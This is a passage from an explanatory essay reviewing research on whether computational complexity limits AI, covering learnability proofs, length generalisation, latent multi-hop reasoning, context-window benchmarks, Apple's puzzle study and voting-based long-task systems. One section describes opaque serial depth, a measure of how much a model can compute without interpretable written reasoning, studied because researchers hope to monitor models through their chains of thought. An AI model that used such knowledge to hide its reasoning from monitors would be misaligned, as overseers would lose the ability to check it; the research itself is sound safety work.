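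Most of *Complexity no Bar to AI* is about the premise that hard problems are solvable only at small sizes. Proofs of hardness usually concern methods that must give exact answers for every input, including the worst one. In practice, people often relax all of these requirements. Besides the exact solution for 85,900 cities, the essay cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was, by 2007, within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Closing that gap would be of little use to a shipping company. Planning problems that are hard in the worst case can be solved quickly even with millions of variables. Chess and Go are also hard when generalised to boards of any size, yet programs play both far better than people do.

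Another way around a hard problem is to change it. A warehouse robot may see less well than a human worker, but its owner can put markers on the floor to guide it. The essay's best example comes from computer security. Breaking a good cipher is hard on average, not only in the worst case, and approximation doesn't help because an almost correct key is useless. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency got access to a great deal of encrypted data by intercepting hardware, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software. The mathematical difficulty of breaking the cipher was one of the least important factors in whether a system was secure.

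In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that learned models also manage complexity through probability. A language model that cannot calculate the next digit of a scrambled code can still give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, which may be the best prediction available without the key. This is a sensible way to handle a system too complex to compute, but it doesn't reveal which digit comes next.

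Branwen also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo's rating implied an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Without draws, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains seem to show diminishing returns as well. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously 11 times as clever. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat, and that increase still had enormous consequences.

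These examples show that a problem's hardness doesn't imply small consequences. They don't establish that the consequences of AI will be large, and some of them depend on facts about a particular problem. Delivery routes allow good approximations, while for some other NP-hard problems even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter defended complexity as a decent rule of thumb, especially when it measures the average computation needed for an approximate answer. That position is reasonable, and more useful than the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer on the limits of AI. But for most tasks people care about, nobody knows how much computation a good-enough answer takes on average.

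### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The most ambitious argument from complexity is about training. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any system people build in the near future can be at best a decoy.

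Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner can draw as many examples as it likes of situations paired with human behaviour. It must find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour in a new situation is appropriate somewhat more often than a random choice would be. The margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of their length. They argue that the problem is intractable even with this low bar.

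The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem about strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which case holds from examples is NP-hard. If a fast learner for AI-by-Learning existed, one could give it the labelled strings and test the program it produced on new ones. That program would do better than guessing exactly when a perfect short program existed. The learner would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most specialists believe is impossible.

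Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this argument. The learner only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof uses labelled strings from an arbitrary source. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players, for instance, make only legal moves. A learner could succeed on data of this kind and fail on the strings, which would break the proof. If the definition instead requires a learner that works on any data, the proof is sound but no longer concerns people. It shows that some functions are not learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

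Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so the same proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have labelled them well since 2012.

The gap appears in a report by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language scholars, on a talk by Van Rooij. The report summarises the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real training methods do make such assumptions. An image network, for example, looks for the same pattern in every part of a picture, which makes it better at photographs but worse at other data. Guerzhoy calls such assumptions a method's inductive bias, and argues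 that any repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. It would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

One possible repair is to concentrate on the hardest things people do, such as carrying out an arbitrary algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the training data includes their written steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the data omits those steps, the problem may be impossible, just as no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this kind of impossibility has little bearing on whether a machine can behave like a person. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees with Van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof it is inevitable.

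In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language at a human level. If producing them is intractable, he reasons, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Of the two, he finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ.

His dilemma leaves out the simpler possibility that a process can be intractable and still reach human-level behaviour. "Intractable" describes how the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, and human-level behaviour is one target of a fixed size. A process that needs exponentially growing computation can still reach it if the target is small enough for the time and resources available, and evolution had billions of years and a whole planet. This also weakens the original theorem. Even a flawless proof that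 the computation needed for learning grows exponentially would not show whether a large computer could reach human-level behaviour, because that depends on the constants and the size of the target, which the theorem does not give.

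## Do trained models learn what their size permits?

Experiments can measure what ordinary training achieves on a particular task, which general theorems about the difficulty of learning do not determine. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which slightly reduces the model's errors on the training examples. It can get stuck at weights that let the model do only part of the task, even when the task is expressible, meaning that other weights would let the model do all of it.

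### Working that runs longer than in training

Qiu and colleagues proved that a single transformer can carry out any computation if it writes enough steps, but they chose its weights by hand. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn such a procedure from short examples and apply it to longer ones, an ability called length generalisation.

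Kraus and colleagues answer this question for an idealised learner, which sees every correct chain of thought up to length n and picks a simple transformer, from a restricted class, that reproduces them all. Earlier work had shown that this learner generalises to longer texts if the procedure it is learning can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language that works mainly by counting tokens. They prove that any yes-or-no problem with a chain of thought in C-RASP is in TC0, the class that already limits a fixed-depth model when it writes no steps. For a yes-or-no problem outside TC0, test lengths can therefore be chosen, based on the training length, so that the learner fails again and again, however long its training examples become.

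The result covers the usual positional encodings and any vocabulary of fixed size. It means written steps make more problems expressible without making more of them reliably learnable at every length. But it doesn't establish the length at which a model fails, so a model might still succeed at twice the training length. It also relies on the unproved belief that tasks such as tracking five cups are outside TC0.

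Trained models can struggle to find the latest of several entries. To work out what a tape cell contains from a log of a Turing machine's steps, a model must find the machine's last write to that cell, and a model that can do this in short logs may fail in long ones. Copying text is also difficult because the model can lose its place when passages repeat.

As a remedy, Kraus and colleagues propose giving every cell its own token, called a signpost, so the model can find entries by name. The log also records both the old and new values for each change. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its entries are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes lead to 1 and only one leads away from it, so the cell now contains 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the model only has to count. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, and the number of tokens grows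 only in proportion to the running time plus the input length.

The vocabulary then has to grow with the problem. A window of N tokens needs N/2 signposts, or 500,000 for a million-token window. At GPT-3's width, their vectors would add about 6 billion weights, which is manageable. Putting a real task into this form is harder, and Kraus and colleagues admit it can be tricky when it isn't obvious what the corresponding Turing machine would look like.

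The experiments on both ideas used models with 25 million parameters, trained on problems up to length 30 and tested up to length 60. One task was parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In the improved format, the model writes "even" and "odd" alternately until it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd. Models trained this way remained accurate at twice the training length, while models trained on ordinary working failed. Parity is in TC0, so the theorem allows models to succeed at it, but whether these models did depended on the format.

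For rearrangements of five objects, models with signposts succeeded on inputs up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes helped further. Kraus and colleagues report only the three best training runs, which they chose partly by performance on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse. Signposts also generally helped three existing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, where they were introduced only through examples in the prompt.

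### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication has been a standard example of the gap since *Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the limits of transformers in tasks that combine many steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues made an unusually clean comparison between two copies of a model with two layers and four attention heads, both trained on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. There are at least 81 million such problems, so memorising the training answers would not solve most of them.

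The first copy trained only on problems and answers. It got under 1% of new problems completely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. The second copy also received worked steps, but the training removed them eight tokens at a time until the model had to answer immediately. It got 100% right. Because the two copies have the same architecture, suitable weights exist for both, but ordinary training did not find them. A model with 12 layers and eight heads also got only about 1% right.

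The product 12 × 34 shows why. The units digit is just 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four products plus a carry affected by all the lower digits. The failed model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, but never the other four. Its errors on those four stopped falling, even though only those digits were left to improve.

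Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of the successful model combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier tokens. The second layer then collects the products needed for the next digit. The researchers also got the two-layer model to 99% without worked steps, by training it to predict the running total behind each digit (such as the 10 in the example) as well as the digit itself. But only someone who already knows how to multiply could have chosen that extra target.

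Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, which goes beyond their evidence. They compared only two small sizes, and they cite a 2023 result in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%, far above 1%, though that result does not show how much of the improvement came from size.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out. A transformer reads the digits in a single row, so digits that belong together can be far apart. If the products of all digit pairs are instead laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. According to the paper, a network that repeats one local rule across this grid needs just 321 parameters. The right layout evidently helps more than a large increase in size, but here too a person worked out the layout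 from the algorithm.

### How many steps can training find?

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer in a single pass.

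With 20,000 practice questions, the model answered new two-step questions almost perfectly. The smallest number tested that worked was 200,000 for three-step questions and 2 million for four-step questions. The number of possible questions grows even faster, from 40,000 to 800,000 to 16 million, so the successful models practised on half, a quarter and an eighth of the possible questions, respectively. The models had clearly learned to combine facts, but they needed far more practice questions for each added step. Practising first on shorter questions reduced the number of four-step questions needed to 100,000.

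The successful four-step model looked up the people one after another, the first in its early layers and the last in its late ones. To support this, Yao and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about attention, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of steps if width, heads and precision stay the same. But at GPT-2's size and 16-bit precision, their formula requires no more than one layer for up to about 1.2 million steps, so it does not explain what they observed.

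*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested a wider range of model sizes on a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the links and names the end of one path, and the model must name the first point on that path. To do better than guessing, it has to follow several links in a row. Each model's training examples used paths of a single length and gave only the correct final answer.

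| Model | Longest path it learned to trace in one pass |
|---|---|
| 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt only | 7 steps |

The table counts any performance clearly above chance, so its figures are generous. Increasing the parameter count 20,000-fold, from 1.6 million to 32 billion, added two steps. Making the smallest model deeper or wider did not raise its limit.

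Even small models are large enough to trace longer paths. In an earlier study, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mix of short and long problems, and the models learned to search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. In the experiments by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, models trained directly on paths of six to eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter paths could then trace paths of up to eight steps. When models were allowed to write out the steps, they learned 20-step paths within 20 training updates.

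Half of a correct strategy does no better than guessing on this puzzle, so training has no partial success to reinforce. Marcus raised the same difficulty about SHA1 in 2023. The puzzle is an extreme case, and on many real tasks a partly correct method does better than guessing.

### A computer in 64,000 weights

Programmers can also skip training and set the weights directly. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* did this to make a transformer emulate a computer with a simple instruction set, and *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. In March 2026, Tzamos (2026) announced a much faster version in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post on *Field Notes*, the blog of the applied-AI company Percepta. The post describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language into which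 programmers can compile C.

The network has seven layers, a width of 36 and about 64,000 weights, not counting those for its vocabulary. GPT-3 has nearly three million times as many. To add 3 and 5, the small network receives instructions to store each number, add them and output the result. It then writes a log of what each instruction does, including the answer 8, and halts. An instruction takes at most five tokens.

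Each attention head compares tokens using only two numbers per token. This lets the software find the best match without checking every earlier token, so the time per look-up grows with the logarithm of the log's length. To read memory address i, for example, a head can give each address j the score 2ij − j². This equals i² − (i − j)², so it is highest when j = i. For addresses up to a million, scores can reach 10^12 while the highest exceeds the next by only 1, so this method needs about 40 bits of precision, whereas many language models use 16.

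Tzamos reports a speed of more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, programs that run correctly for millions of steps, and a perfect score on hard Sudokus. One famously difficult puzzle took less than three minutes, or at most about 5 million tokens at that speed. These are the company's own claims, but they are plausible because the earlier academic work showed that weights can encode a program exactly.

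This network writes out every step, so the result is little evidence of what language models can do in a single pass. The network also has to be given the Sudoku solver, which a laptop would run in a fraction of a second. But if a network this small can calculate exactly for millions of steps, lack of size cannot be why models with billions of weights make mistakes in long written calculations.

### What deployed models do without written steps

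In 2024 the evidence on single-pass reasoning in large models was discouraging. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two of these facts without writing out intermediate steps, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

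Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One of his examples asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and it must answer without writing out its reasoning.

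| Model | Two look-ups | Three look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4's result for three look-ups may be just guessing. With four look-ups, every model scored at or near chance. The best score for two look-ups rose about sixfold in under three years, although the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The three companies that made the models have not published the models' sizes, so the table measures progress across generations, and size is only one part of that progress.

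For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two look-ups and from 18% to 34% on three. These filler tokens contain no intermediate steps, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. They add no layers between the question and the answer. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it by starting the model's reply himself, and he concedes a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

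If each look-up succeeded independently, Gemini's score of 60% on two look-ups would mean about 77% on each, which predicts 46% on three and 36% on four. It scored lower on both, and at four it was close to guessing. The questions differ between the tests, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that long chains fail for some reason besides occasional forgetting, possibly because the model runs out of layers. Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained all the facts in tables and repeated the problem, making no mistakes with three look-ups and getting more than 75% right with four, so recalling facts from the weights must account for much of the difficulty.

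Greenblatt also tested Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that models would continue to struggle to combine facts in this way. Gao's easier question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. Gemini answered it correctly about 80% of the time with filler tokens, while Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar questions, asking for the element's name instead of a number reduced Opus 4.5's accuracy from 85.7% to 7.3% and Gemini's from 89% to 36%. A model can therefore fail a question because of one extra look-up, even when it handles the rest easily.

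On the path puzzle, progress has been slower. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 traced paths of five steps, only one more than GPT-4o.

### How much of the available depth do models use?

Safety researchers want to know how much a model can work out without writing it down, because they hope to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as written reasoning. They also published software that calculates an upper bound on this depth for any neural network.

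*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B on a text of 256,000 tokens. The number is so large because it counts small operations, and each layer is made up of many of them. It is still lower than the 40,000 consecutive rounds in Marcus's SHA1 example.

This ceiling has not risen much. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, finds that a closely related measure depends strongly on the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years across models with published weights. A change of design could raise this measure much faster. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemma 4, revises a whole block of text over several rounds. Its bound is 28.6 times as high as Gemma 4's if people cannot interpret what it passes from one round to the next, but only 1.1 times as high if they can.

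Trained models do far less than even their current size permits. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, so it could trace a path of about 60 steps if it followed one link per layer, but fine-tuning produced a strategy for only five steps.

The work models do per pass rises with scale, as the scaling argument predicts, but much more slowly than their size, and it remains far below the theoretical maximum. On these tasks, the choice of training examples has mattered more than scale. Small networks that started with easier problems reached at least 15 steps of search, while models trained without that help went from three steps to five when given 20,000 times as many parameters.

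## Does a longer context give proportionally more ability?

A model's context window has to hold both the text it reads and the reasoning it writes out. Doubling the window would double the model's ability only if the model used a long text as effectively as a short one.

### A million tokens on paper

GPT-4's standard context window held 8,000 tokens in June 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of 2 million by May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had one of 10 million in April 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI, which collected these figures, estimates that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023.

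Leading models have not kept up that pace. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM-5.3 all accept up to 1 million tokens, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026). That is half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted in 2024. Long inputs can also cost more per token. The programmer Simon Willison reported in March 2026 that Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 above 272,000, while Anthropic charged its standard price up to 1 million.

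Epoch AI also estimated the usable length of each model's context window, meaning the longest input on which the model still reaches 80% accuracy on two long-text benchmarks.

| Model | Advertised window | Usable length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

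The model with the longest window has by far the shortest usable length in this table. The best usable length rose more than 250-fold in nine months, faster than windows grew. But the estimates are very noisy. Four releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025 had the same advertised window but scored 122,505, 13,643, 25,747 and 876,930 tokens.

### Finding one line or using all of them

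In the usual retrieval test, called a needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence, such as "The code for the blue door is 48213", in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for the code. On RULER, a set of such tests from 2024, most models could use no more than half of the context length their makers claimed. That result is now out of date for simple retrieval. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that frontier models reliably find RULER's needles in more than a million tokens.

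OOLONG, a test from 2025, requires a model to use the whole text. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the input is a long list of unlabeled questions. The model has to classify nearly every question by the kind of answer it asks for and then combine the results, for instance to count how many ask for a place. GPT-5 scored 44% on lists of 131,000 tokens, which fill less than half of its 272,000-token window.

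Zhang and colleagues also wrote a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on inputs of only 32,000 tokens. The correct answer can be a very long list, so part of this failure may come from writing the answer rather than reading the input.

The three tests differ in how much the work grows as the text gets longer. If the text becomes ten times longer, there is still one needle to find, but ten times as many lines to classify and a hundred times as many pairs to compare. A model's usable context length therefore depends on the task.

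Some of the decline comes from length alone. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally hard while the input grew, and its name for the resulting loss of quality, "context rot", has stuck. Newer models still show it:

- **At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.** *General Decision Models* (2026) reran two older tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. One was a multiple-choice form of NoLiMa, a 2025 retrieval test in which the question shares few words with the sentence that answers it. Accuracy fell as the input grew, although 16,000 tokens is under 2% of GLM-5.3's window. On the other test, the models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text.
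- **At 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.** *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at these two lengths, and the median loss was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points and fell behind several much smaller models. One model lost nothing.
- **At 8,000 to 1 million tokens.** *ATLAS* (2026) found that up to 128,000 tokens, most of its 26 models lost about the same number of points each time the input doubled in length. Beyond that, some dropped abruptly while others held up. Models that reason before answering scored higher at every length and lost a smaller share of their score.

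*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the easier questions, but all failed badly on the harder ones. The test capped most outputs at 16,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of room to work through the problem.

A change of design can extend retrieval much further. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that selects relevant parts of a stored text and attends only to those. Its question-answering score fell by 8.8% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, while the score of the small model it was built from had collapsed by the time the text reached 512,000 tokens. But a short passage is usually enough to answer these questions, so the result mainly measures retrieval, as the needle tests do, and doesn't show that the model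 could do OOLONG at that length.

### Apple's puzzles

A text also gets long when a model writes many steps of its own. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Sikka and Sikka cited, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size.

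| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with n disks | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue pieces along a row | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
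| Blocks World: rearrange n blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern | Varied widely between models and settings |

Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

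The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus and made three objections. Some models cut their lists of moves short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". Apple counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he had run too few trials for reliable statistics.

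Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple removed them from a later version of the paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But output limits do not explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the 8-disk solution needs only 2,550. The models also made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255. The failure at three pairs in River Crossing also remains valid, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

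The programs are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning, and the standard Hanoi program is probably in the training data. They also questioned whether a model that cannot carry out steps reliably could write complex code. Lawsen's result partly answers this, since one of the models that failed at 8 disks could write a program that handles 15, which is enough for anyone who only needs the puzzle solved.

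These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the sizes in the table are not limits for current models.

### What a 1% error rate does

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate the longest task a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

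| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step lets a model complete a task ten times as long. But on a test of single steps, the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would be almost invisible. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can give a false impression that scaling has stopped improving models.

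One experiment tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, such as 17 for "apple" and −40 for "grape". At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, so "apple" followed by "grape" gives 17 and then −23. All but the smallest models got the first step almost always right. Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though the task needs no knowledge that a small model lacks. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of this group, had to answer without writing out its reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If errors were independent and equally likely at every turn, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below the model's accuracy on the first.

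The error rate rises during the task because the record of earlier turns gets longer and because models are more likely to go wrong after seeing their own errors. Sinha and colleagues rewrote that record so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and with mistakes in the record it was lower still. Larger models were no less prone to go wrong after seeing their own errors.

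Models that reason before each answer did not have this second problem, and they could also do far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If these are lengths at 50% success, the study's usual threshold, they correspond to accuracies of 99.97% and 99.84% per step. The fivefold difference in task length would then correspond to a difference of only 0.13 percentage points in accuracy per step.

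Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate either. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. A model with that error rate would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, though the rules are the same. The simple formula shows how much small errors matter, but it can't predict where a particular model will fail.

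### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gives the model only a short text in each call: the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the new position. The next call starts with an empty context window and receives that move and position along with the strategy.

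The error rate per move, measured this way, stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. This supports the view that much of the trouble in Apple's tests came from the accumulated text, since each move is no harder in a large puzzle. However, each MAKER call also includes the exact position, which a model writing one long list has to track itself.

A low error rate is still not enough for a million moves, so MAKER samples several answers for each move and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, when all the wrong answers agree, the correct move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, its chance of completing the puzzle without voting is less than one in 10^455. With a lead of two votes the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%.

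This improvement takes little computation because three votes are usually enough to reach a lead of three. As a task gets longer, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows in proportion to s × log s. The method depends on splitting the task into small pieces, because votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if each step is 99% accurate, the whole job would take more than 10,000 times as much computation with 1,000 steps per call as with one.

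Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Most errors in the experiment were not of this kind, but one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

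The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with using OpenAI's other models, because a better model would still have had to make every call. Even so, the run took more than 3 million calls to produce a list that an ordinary program prints in about a second.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied almost all of the decomposition themselves. They decided that one move was one step, chose what information to pass from call to call, and put a strategy that solves the puzzle in every prompt. Models often propose the same strategy, but the researchers deliberately did not test whether models could find it. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question, and report only preliminary success with a version that splits up multiplication problems by itself.

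Repeated sampling does not always help. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues combined several outputs from smaller models and did not get the improvement a larger model gave. MAKER may have done better because it corrects each step before the next begins, so mistakes never enter the record.

### Letting the model query its own input

The Recursive Language Models of Zhang and colleagues leave more of the splitting to the model. The software stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python program, outside the context window. The model at first receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and how it begins. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The program can combine the results without putting them all in the main model's window. For OOLONG, for example, the program can send batches of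 lines to be classified and then count the results itself.

In the tests, GPT-5 was the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. The summaries column shows results for an agent that condenses earlier text when the context window fills up.

| Test | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | Recursive, one level |
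|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a collection of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

Allowing the pieces to be split further, up to three levels deep, raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76 at a cost of $0.39. Costs varied widely around the average because a run that goes badly can keep making calls. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the average. The method has no clear advantage on short inputs, and it was consistently better than GPT-5 alone only above about 16,000 tokens.

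Much of the gain comes simply from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64 on CodeQA, 94 on BrowseComp-Plus and 52 on OOLONG when the researchers gave it the input as a file. It did slightly better than the one-level recursive system on the first two. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the program has to make many calls.

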